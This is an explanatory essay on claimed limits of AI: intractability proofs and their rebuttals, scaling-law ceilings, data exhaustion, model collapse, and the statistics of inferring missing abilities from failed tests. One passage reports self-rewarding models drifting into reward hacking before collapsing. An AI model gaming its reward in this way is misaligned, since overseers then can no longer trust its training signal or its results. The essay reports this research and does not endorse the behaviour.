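The broadest claim of unlearnability is about human intelligence as a whole. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought may be a form of computation but claim to prove that creating human-level AI is intractable. To make the claim precise, they imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and can freely use any present or future learning method.

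The data consist of pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia can keep drawing pairs from a distribution D. A situation is a string of n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s. The problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A such that

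*Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).*

The method must find such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be very small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/n^d for some constant d.

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n², an algorithm that succeeded 1.01 per cent of the time would be good enough. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set this low standard to make a proof of intractability more convincing.

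The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which they describe as somewhat unnatural and without any special connection to human cognition. It provides a way of drawing pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one, together with a number k and a promise that one of two statements is true:

1. Some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x.
2. No program of at most k bits, however slow, predicts y with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

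The task is to decide which statement is true. With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the advantage over guessing in the second statement is at most 1/2^100, which is negligible. A 2022 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no efficient algorithm can always distinguish the two cases, even though they are almost as different as they could be. The theorem depends on the standard assumption that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP.

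Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

1. Suppose that M is a fast method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its pairs to M as if they were situations and behaviours, with K = k and with 0 and 1 as the only behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on new pairs from the same instance.
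4. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
5. If that program does noticeably better than guessing, conclude that the first statement is true. Otherwise, conclude that the second is.

If a perfect program exists, at least one run of M will very probably produce a program that beats guessing. If the second statement is true, no such program exists. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem, so M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

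They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that people who call human-level AI inevitable are wrong. They call existing systems "decoys" that behave differently from people in exponentially many situations and seem human only in tests that are not rigorous. They extend the conclusion to abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not get around the problem, because a tractable way of making and combining the pieces would be a tractable way of making the whole.

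### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof does not support these conclusions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly the same as human-level AI. He locates the error in the second step of the reduction, where M is supposed to learn from human behaviour but the proof gives it pairs from an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. A method could work well on data from human behaviour and fail on these pairs. Van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for both distributions, although the only condition on the second is that a fast program can sample from it.

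The reduction is valid if M must succeed on every distribution that meets this condition, and Guerzhoy reports that the paper's appendix requires this. But AI-by-Learning is then the problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples. Theorists have long known that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions, and the ciphers already show it. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use; for instance, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess.

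To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same steps would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet a convolutional network learned to do it in 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the photographs have a fixed size, while their theorem is about what happens as n grows, and they accept that small cases may be solvable. Another of Guerzhoy's examples avoids this reply. The same steps would show that no method can learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is easy to learn for images of any size.

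He argues that van Rooij and colleagues draw a conclusion about one distribution from a worst-case result about many. Satisfiability is a familiar example of why this inference fails. The general problem is NP-complete, but a fast method solves every formula in which each condition involves only two variables. Anyone who claims that a particular formula is hard has to show that it lacks such helpful structure.

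Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their assumptions make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the real one, so the real task must be at least as hard. Perfect data and a low standard of success do make the task easier. But Dr. Ingenia's method also has to succeed on every samplable distribution, which is harder than succeeding only on human behaviour, so the argument fails.

They can partly answer the charge that their distribution is arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate the data. According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and a social media post by van Rooij imply that this condition matters. He replies that it still allows data no person would produce, such as strings that break all the rules of grammar. A report on one of van Rooij's talks by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, correctly says that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions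 on the class of models", but the disputed assumption is about the data.

Van Rooij and colleagues also answer the objection that existing AI often seems human-like, saying that strict tests reveal large differences from people. Those differences are real, but they do not show that a system fails the theorem's standard, which is only to do slightly better than guessing. Sensible replies to a question are a tiny fraction of all possible strings of the same length, and language models regularly produce them, so the models do far better than chance at the lengths people have tested. The theorem can be consistent with this success if it is only about what happens as situations become longer without limit, but then it gives no basis for a forecast about the next few decades.

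### What a repaired proof would need

A proof about human-level AI would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues represent it by the set B_s but do not specify the set's members. The proof would also have to describe the distribution of human situations and behaviours well enough to show that it contains the structure of a known hard problem. Guerzhoy does not claim that this is impossible, or that human behaviour is learnable.

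One possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms. If someone encrypts messages by hand, the data on human behaviour include the outputs of a cipher. Guerzhoy points out that people usually need pen and paper to do this, and that learning may be much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out both the steps and the secret key, a machine may be unable to predict the encrypted message, but another person could not predict it either, so the failure would not make the machine less capable than a human. Guerzhoy also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may mostly use known ones, and a learner could find programs for those in its training data.

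The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the preferences built into a learner. A learner with suitable preferences may succeed where a blind search would fail, as convolutional networks do with photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never discover a suitable bias for human-level AI, but nobody has proved that none exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some algorithm A generates human behaviour, and they allow Dr. Ingenia to use any conceivable learning method. One such method ignores the data and prints A. Nobody knows how to write it, but it is fast and it succeeds, so AI-by-Learning is tractable if D is the single distribution of actual human behaviour. A repaired theorem would have to either cover a class of distributions, such as the behaviour of every human-like population that might have evolved, or restrict the learning methods, for example to gradient descent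 from random weights. With the second repair, the theorem would no longer apply to every future method.

### The argument from human existence

In his later taxonomy of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy argues that the existence of people is evidence against claims of intractability. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P = NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, then either P = NP, which most theorists believe is false, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. We might observe such an event only because we would not exist without it. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe that the event happened.

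There are other possibilities. Intractability concerns how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, and evolution only had to produce organisms of one finite size. It may have taken billions of years and a whole planet to do this, or the particular case may have been easier than the worst one. Guerzhoy makes the same point about satisfiability in his rebuttal. Nature's success with one instance does not require P = NP, nor does it show that engineers have the resources to repeat the process.

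Evolution also solved a different problem from Dr. Ingenia's, because it could arrive at any organism that survived and did not have to reproduce a given set of behaviours. In cryptography, choosing a random key and encrypting a message with it is easy, but recovering somebody else's key from the messages can be infeasible. Similarly, producing some intelligent system could be feasible even if reconstructing human intelligence from examples of what people do is not. The existence of humans is therefore good evidence against the claim in van Rooij and colleagues' abstract that creating human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", but weaker evidence about whether it can be learned from data.

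Children learn to speak from a few years of experience, and some inductive bias must make this possible. The inherited part of that bias has to fit in the genome and the cells that read it. The genome has about three billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each. But children also act on the world, ask questions and hear corrections, so their success does not show that a machine could learn the same things from recorded text.

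## Ceilings inferred from scaling curves and the supply of data

Some arguments that AI will stop improving are based on measurements rather than proofs. Researchers train a series of increasingly large models, fit a curve to their errors and extend it. If the curve flattens out, or falls so slowly that the next improvement would cost more than anyone can pay, they infer a ceiling.

### Scaling laws and the cost of lower error

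Developers measure a language model's prediction error by its loss. For each token of a text that the model has not seen, they take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and then they average over the text. A token with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 adds three. A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model, the amount of training data or the amount of computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

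*L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)*

Here C is the amount of computation, A is a positive constant, and the exponent α determines how fast the loss falls. L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches as C grows. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) equates this floor with the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that remains however good the predictor is.

If the floor is zero, cutting the loss by a factor of k takes k^(1/α) times the computation.

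| Exponent α | Loss after ten times the computation | Computation to halve the loss | Computation to cut the loss tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% of before | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 79% of before | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | 89% of before | about 1 million times | 10^20 times |

Shrinking gains are not evidence of a floor, because the gains shrink at every step with or without one. With an exponent of 0.1 and no floor, three successive tenfold increases in computation reduce a loss of 100 to 79, then 63, then 50.

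The exponent that researchers find depends on whether they allow for a floor in the loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that nearly all published studies that leave out the floor report an exponent of about 0.05. In one case the exponent is 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one, and the curve with a floor fits much better. With the first exponent, cutting the loss tenfold would take about 8 × 10^14 times the computation. With the second, cutting the part of the loss above the floor tenfold would take about 2 × 10^8 times. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can easily make an exponent look less than half its real size.

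### Coveney and Succi's argument

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, use this calculation to argue that language models will never be reliable enough for science. They take their exponents from a 2020 paper by OpenAI researchers, which gives about 0.075 for the number of weights, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computation, and round them up to 0.1 to be generous. They treat the loss as if it were the error in a numerical simulation and assume the exponents will stay the same.

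Coveney and Succi compare language models with the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by averaging random samples. The method's error falls with an exponent of 0.5, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times the computation, which scientists already find hard to tolerate. For a language model, the same reduction takes ten billion times the resources if the exponent is 0.1, and 10^20 times the computing power if it is 0.05. They conclude that raising the models' reliability to scientific standards is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

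Coveney and Succi also suggest why the exponents are so small. A network learns by turning simple bell-shaped distributions into more complicated ones, which can have long tails of rare, extreme values, and estimating such tails takes far more data. They present this mechanism as a likely candidate, not a proven cause. Another possible reason is that larger data sets contain more accidental correlations.

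The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion also requires that the exponent stays the same over an enormous range and that a model's loss is a good measure of how often it gets a task right.

### Whether the exponent will stay the same

Extending a scaling law has sometimes worked well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* reports that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most 1/10,000 of its computation. That extended the curve by a factor of 10^4, whereas Coveney and Succi extend it by 10^10 or 10^20. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can change from one regime to another. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that even the power-law form may be an artefact of overly constrained fits.

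Still, the exponent seems hard to change. According to *Fast and Simplex*, recent studies found that most proposed techniques shift the curve without changing its exponent. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that general features of current language models determine the exponents, largely regardless of the data and design details. They think other kinds of network might have better exponents. So it is reasonable to assume a constant exponent for current networks and training methods, but not for every future method.

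Even with a fixed exponent, a better method can greatly reduce the computation needed to reach a given loss by lowering the constant A. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, lowering A by 10 per cent cuts the computation needed to about an eighth, because 0.9^20 is about 0.12. A smaller exponent makes extra computation less effective at reducing loss, so the same improvement in method saves more of it.

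Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same level of capability. Thirteen years at that rate would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 13 billion, which is more than the ten billion in Coveney and Succi's calculation. Their figure assumes a method that never improves. The 13 billion is not a forecast, since it comes from extending a trend as boldly as they do.

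### Lower loss and better answers

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are irrelevant to any particular task. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and a model goes from guessing among 1,024 options to knowing the answer. The loss on that token falls by ten bits, but the average falls by only 0.001 bits.

A model can have a higher loss than another and still make fewer mistakes. Suppose two models take a test in which each question has two possible answers. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every question. Its average loss is 0.74 bits, but it makes no mistakes if it always chooses the more probable answer. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions out of ten and 0.01 on the tenth. Its average loss is only 0.68 bits, but it gets a tenth of the questions wrong by the same rule.

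Coveney and Succi concede that the loss is only a "pseudo-metric" and that zero loss may not even be desirable. They reply that the difference between loss and error would disappear if models had to do quantitative scientific work. But loss and error still differ in the example, where the questions have exact answers.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of scaling, recalls in Fortune (2025) his 2022 objection that the measures that improved with scale were not the ones that mattered. If he is right, a falling loss does not guarantee new abilities, nor does a slow fall rule them out.

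Long tasks support Coveney and Succi's argument better. A system that gets each of 1,000 dependent steps right 99.9 per cent of the time completes the whole task only 37 per cent of the time. To complete the task 99 per cent of the time, the system would need an error rate per step about a hundred times lower. If that error rate fell as a power law in computation with an exponent of 0.1, the improvement would take 10^20 times the computation.

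Developers can also use more computation when the model answers, which can reduce error much faster. Suppose a system succeeds in half its attempts and a checker can recognise a correct result. All ten of ten attempts will fail only once in 1,024 times, so ten times the computation reduces the error rate from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. This requires a reliable checker and attempts that fail independently rather than repeat the same mistake. Coveney and Succi leave reasoning models out of their analysis and acknowledge that the loss is an even weaker guide to those models' performance. They doubt that agents built from language models will scale sustainably, but see promise in systems where a language model makes proposals and other components evaluate them.

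Some tasks do have a ceiling. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives one for each task from how much the available context can reduce uncertainty about the output. No model can reliably answer "When is my next meeting?" without seeing a calendar. Adding the calendar to the prompt raises the ceiling, while more training does not. If the request is ambiguous, some uncertainty remains no matter how much context the model has.

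### When the text runs out

A separate argument for a ceiling is that developers will run out of training text. *Fast and Simplex* gives a scaling law with separate terms for the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

*L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

If the amount of training text, D, stops growing, a larger model can only reduce the middle term, so the loss stays above E + B/D^β. Computation is used best when the size of the model and the amount of text each grow roughly with the square root of the computation. The ten billion times more computation in Coveney and Succi's example would therefore call for about 100,000 times more text. *Fast and Simplex* already describes the supply of high-quality text as an emerging bottleneck.

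This argument gives good reason to doubt that training ever larger models of the present kind on ever more human writing will reach very low loss. It does not cover learners with a better inductive bias, which may need far fewer examples, as children do. It also does not cover systems that collect new data by running programs, playing games or doing experiments. Developers can also train a model on text it wrote itself, but that raises the question of whether the model can learn anything from it.

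### Models trained on their own output

According to Web Directions, Hector Zenil proved that a model trained on its own output deteriorates if the share of outside data tends to zero. The current version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), corrects this claim, describing it as too strong.

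The analysis starts with a model that learns to imitate its predecessor from unlimited samples. If the predecessor produces text with distribution Q and the successor with distribution R, the expected loss is

*H(Q) + D(Q‖R)*

where H(Q) is the unpredictability of the predecessor's text, and D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when they are equal. The best possible successor is an exact copy, so pure imitation leads to neither improvement nor collapse.

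Deterioration comes from finite samples. If each model copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from its predecessor, any output missing from the sample is lost permanently. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the probability that two random outputs differ. On average, it falls by a fraction 1/N in each generation. With samples of 100, an average of 37 per cent of the original diversity remains after 100 generations. The result applies to this simple resampling, not to the training of neural networks in general.

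Zenil and colleagues then add outside data. If g is the share of outside data in a given generation, P is the distribution of that data, and Q is the current model's distribution, then the next model's distribution is g × P + (1 − g) × Q. Each generation therefore multiplies the remaining gap between the model and P by 1 − g. The table ignores sampling error.

| Outside share in successive generations | Gap left after 9 generations | Gap left after 99 | Gap left in the long run |
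|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 10% | 1% | None |

The outside share tends to zero in both of the lower rows, but the model reaches P only in the last, because the shares there add up to infinity. With finite samples, the gap between the model and P still closes if the sample size also grows fast enough. So a shrinking outside share does not have to lead to collapse.

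Zenil and colleagues call their thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". It does not cover systems in which something independent of the model determines what counts as success. A chess program can generate all its own games because the rules determine who won. A model can also learn from its own proofs if a proof checker rejects the invalid ones, or from its own programs if a computer measures how fast they run. They see a harder problem in open-ended improvement, where the system may have to improve its own standards of judgement. They also write that leading systems, including Fable and Astra, are no longer purely statistical language models, because their developers already add methods that build and test explicit models.

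An outside check does not guarantee that a model will improve by training on its own output. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that Qwen-2.5 models trained on their own programs improved at first and then collapsed, even though an automatic grader tested the code. The paper covers one model family and one training algorithm, so it does not claim that the result is universal. The evidence is less encouraging when models grade themselves. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which models rewarded themselves for agreeing with their own majority answer. They improved at first, but prolonged training led to reward hacking (gaming the reward instead of doing the task) and a sudden collapse.

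### Too expensive now, or impossible

Coveney and Succi's calculation gives the resources needed to cut loss tenfold for one kind of system, one training method and one exponent. "Impossible" is a stronger claim, because it means that no amount of resources would be enough. A scaling law supports that claim only for a loss below its floor, which depends on the information available to the model. The floor does not limit what a system can do with tools, repeated attempts or a different kind of training.

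The price of a given level of performance can fall quickly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These are the company's own figures, and they cover the cost of using the model, not training it. Even so, a claim that a task is too expensive for AI may be out of date within a year.

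### The trend to late 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is the broadest available measure of whether progress has slowed. According to Epoch AI, it combines at least four benchmark scores for each model and draws on more than three dozen benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the index, notes that only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful and that scores shift slightly whenever Epoch recalculates them.

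In data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among models without reasoning training, the highest score rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Extending the slower trend to June 2026 gives about 144 points, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. The change in training method had made the old trend useless as a forecast, at least on this index.

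Coveney and Succi cite GPT-4.5 as an example of diminishing returns because it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o but wasn't substantially better at mathematics and science. The index partly supports them. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, well above GPT-4o but five points below o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. Making models larger had become a poor way to improve them, but OpenAI could still improve them by training them to reason.

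A rising index does not refute Coveney and Succi's main claim. It measures progress per year, not per unit of computation, so rapid growth in computation could produce a steady rise despite diminishing returns. It also measures general performance, whereas they are concerned with reliability. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and reports correctly in all five attempts, which is less consistent than most scientists would accept from an instrument.

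A short pause in the index would be weak evidence of a ceiling. No model in Epoch's data beat Claude Fable 5's score in the 12 weeks after its release, but o1's earlier record stood for 15 weeks. For a record-setting model released on 19 November 2026, Epoch's trend predicts a score of 168.3, with a 90 per cent interval from 164.7 to 174.4. Several records in a row below that range would show that progress had slowed, but a single one could be chance.

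A slowdown in benchmark scores supports the claim of a ceiling only if it continues while developers are still increasing computation and trying new methods. Otherwise it might only reflect smaller budgets or postponed releases. The benchmarks would also need to have enough difficult questions left, because scores flatten when models already answer almost every question correctly. The strongest evidence would be a curve for the task itself that levelled off at the same error rate under several methods, including ones that use tools and repeated attempts.

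## How much an unseen ability counts as evidence that it is missing

Many claims that an AI system cannot do something are based on unsuccessful searches for the ability, rather than on a proof or a trend. The strength of this evidence depends on the search's detection power, which is the probability that it would have revealed the ability if the system had it.

### Bayes' theorem and detection power

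Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence comes in. Let p be the probability, before a test, that the system has the ability, and let d be the test's detection power. Assume for now that a system without the ability never passes. A failure can then come about in two ways. The system may have the ability while the test misses it, which has probability p(1 − d), or the system may lack the ability, which has probability 1 − p. After a failure, the probability that the system has the ability is therefore

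*p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)).*

Suppose 500 out of 1,000 systems have an ability, so that p is 0.5. A test with a detection power of 0.8 finds the ability in 400 of them and misses it in 100. The 500 systems without the ability also fail, so 100 of the 600 failures, or 17 per cent, come from systems that have it. If the detection power is 0.2, the test misses the ability in 400 systems, which make up 44 per cent of the 900 failures. The table gives the probability that a system has the ability, given that it failed the test.

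| Probability before the test | d = 0 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 17% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 88% | 64% | 8% |

If a test has any chance of detecting an ability, a failure is some evidence that the ability is missing. It is strong evidence only if the test would very probably have detected the ability. Two people who accept the same result can still disagree if they started with different estimates. After a failure on a test with a detection power of 0.8, someone who initially saw a 90 per cent chance that the system had the ability still thinks it probably does, while someone who started at 10 per cent has almost ruled it out.

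In a 2009 paper on the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that an observation counts against a hypothesis if it was less probable under that hypothesis than under its rival. One of his examples is a fishing net with holes so large that small fish always escape. Catching no small fish with it is no evidence about whether any are there, because none would be caught either way. Another is the search for fossils of intermediate species. Finding such a fossil would show that the species existed. But if the chance of finding one is 1 in 100 even when the species existed, then finding none multiplies the odds that it existed by 0.99, which hardly changes them.

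A system without the ability can also pass some tests by luck. If it does so with probability f, (1 − p)(1 − f) replaces 1 − p in the formula, and a failure counts against the ability only if d is greater than f. For example, a system that guesses which of three cups hides a ball is right one time in three. If d = 0.8, a single wrong answer lowers the probability that the system has the ability from 50 per cent to 23 per cent, compared with 17 per cent if guessing could not succeed.

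The detection power, d, has to allow for the chance that the test itself is faulty. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault that makes every system fail, d is at most 0.9 even if the test is otherwise perfect. A failure then cannot lower the probability that a system has the ability from 50 per cent to below 9 per cent. Asking more questions on the same test does not change this limit. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists three reasons why a model may fail a question it could have answered: random variation in its output, ambiguous wording, and an error in the software that reads the answer. Repetition averages out the random variation, but a software error can affect every answer in the same way.

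### Zero successes in n attempts

If a system succeeds with probability r on each independent attempt, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − r)^n. This equals 5 per cent when r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 3 per cent. If the true rate were higher, the probability of 100 failures in a row would have been below 5 per cent.

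Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that were not observed in a trial. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, but tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects. If nobody asked the patients about headaches, 3/n is not an upper bound on the headache rate.

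The bound is also not an estimate, since the true rate may be far below it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that appear only after a drug is on the market, which can make those side effects look more common than they are. If a side effect does not appear in a trial of 300 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 per cent, even if the true rate is one in 100,000.

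With AI systems, the more common mistake is to treat a short run of failures as proof that the success rate is zero. A system that succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 100 times in a row about 90 per cent of the time, since 0.999^100 is about 0.905. The detection power of 100 attempts is therefore just under 10 per cent, and if they all fail, a 50 per cent probability that the system has this ability falls only to 47.5 per cent. Raising the detection power to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts.

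Such a rare success can still matter. If a program can check the answers, someone who makes 5,000 attempts will get at least one right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for a model's probability of solving a task. Success is a "statistical impossibility" below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, and the model solves the task reliably above the upper one, which is much higher. A hundred failures are good evidence that a model is below the upper threshold, but they can't show that it is below the lower one.

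Researchers who can read a model's internal probabilities can estimate how likely a rare success is before they see one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely a model is to produce a given output for each of many test queries, even if it never produces it. It then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to the much larger number of queries that users will send. For specific harmful outputs, the method predicted how often users would send queries with a high probability of producing them, although the test set contained no such queries. However, the result depends on the statistical model, and using a log-normal curve led to extreme underestimates. The method also gives little information about users who send queries unlike the ones in the test.

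The rule of three requires attempts that represent the whole task. A thousand failures on one question put a tight bound on the success rate for that question, but the model might solve half of the others.

### Performance and competence

A system may have an ability and still fail a task for an unrelated reason. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish competence from performance, as Noam Chomsky did for language in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes competence as the internal knowledge behind a capacity, and performance as a system's observable behaviour when it uses that capacity. A fluent English speaker who says "swimmed" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim".

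Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish what a machine knows from what it does, as they do with infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they did not know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists got around this by showing them puppet shows. The babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised, which suggests that they did know. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to it. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened the conclusion that chimpanzees cannot learn language.

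The same approach has changed how researchers interpret some machine errors. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, labelled a meaningless pattern of bars a "crossword puzzle". It had to choose from a fixed list of labels that did not include "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of labels from that list, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict, so the error was closer to human judgment than it looked.

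Firestone describes another case, in which networks classified a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. After researchers trained such networks on pictures in which texture did not indicate the object, the networks classified by shape. Firestone takes this as a sign that the networks had never needed to use shape. But because the researchers had changed the training, the result shows that networks of this design can learn to use shape, not that the original networks already could.

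An obstacle to performance lowers the detection power, so by Bayes' theorem a failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing. When someone excuses a failure by saying that the model "really can" do the task but something got in the way, the excuse is worth taking seriously if they name the obstacle and predict that the model will succeed without it, because the prediction can then be tested by removing the obstacle.

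### What it means for a model to have a capability

Searching for an ability also requires a definition of having one. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from a definition that they believe most machine-learning researchers use implicitly. On this definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions, which include the prompt and the method of picking tokens from the model's probabilities.

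On this account, a model can have an ability and still fail under one prompt, because it might succeed under another. The account also requires reliability, which rules out lucky successes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It could print any proof ever written, but nobody would say it can do mathematics.

The definition is still too broad, because it counts successes that have nothing to do with the task. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model will give the right answer without doing the addition. Any model that can copy text would count as capable of every task, because a user could put the answer to each question in the prompt.

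Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They call directing output at the task "trying", without claiming that models have intentions. One way to test for trying is to vary the input. If a model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model that was told to output 57 fails this test because it still gives 57 for 24 + 34.

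The condition helps to explain refusals. Training a model to decline harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries, and Harding and Sharadin argue that for most capabilities it does not change how well the model does when it tries. A thousand refusals are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to comply. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new one, but they accept that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. By that reasoning, the fact that Molmo2 learned to follow the cups after three minutes of training is some indirect evidence that the released model could already do it.

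Harding and Sharadin's account still has one of the problems of generous definitions. It counts a model as having an ability if the model reliably succeeds under *some* set of background conditions, so a defender of the model can always blame a failure on a prompt that nobody has tried. The claim that the model has the ability is then unfalsifiable, and nobody can ever establish that it lacks it. In the evaluation procedure they propose, the evaluator tries several sets of conditions and concludes that the model is unable if there is no set under which it reliably succeeds. But the evaluator knows only about the sets that were tried. Drawing a conclusion about the rest requires an estimate of detection power, the probability that the tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

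Their procedure also discards outputs where the model was not trying, which creates another loophole. If an evaluator discards 990 of 1,000 answers and the model gets nine of the other ten right, it scores 90 per cent. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from such a narrow range of questions, and they want evaluators to register in advance how they will test whether the model is trying.

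A definition of ability can also be too strict. If a sceptic may dismiss any success as memorised or accidental, the claim that the model lacks the ability becomes unfalsifiable. Memorisation does happen, but it can be tested for, because a model that has only memorised answers should fail on new questions of the same kind. Both sides can avoid these problems by fixing the permitted methods, the budget and the rule for excluding answers before the test. The claim that a model cannot do a task with any prompt at all is untestable, but the claim that it cannot do the task by any method within a stated budget can at least be found to be false.

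### From tested models to a whole class

A claim about a class of systems also covers models that nobody has tested. If 30 models chosen at random from a class all fail, the exact version of the rule of three gives, at 95 per cent confidence, an upper bound of 9.5 per cent on the share of the class that would pass. This result is weaker than the claim that none would pass.

Real samples are much less informative, because AI developers use similar designs, training methods and web text. Suppose the 30 models belong to five families, and the members of a family always pass or fail together. Then there are only five independent failures, and the upper bound rises to 45 per cent. The models that failed Liu and Lee's shell game may well have failed for a shared reason, since one of them succeeded after brief fine-tuning, and in that case each additional failure added little evidence.

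It is easier to show that current models fail at a task, because an evaluator can test most of the leading ones. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries. If 99 per cent of a city's residents say they have never been burgled, burglary there is at least rare, but the same answer from only 10 per cent of residents is much weaker evidence.

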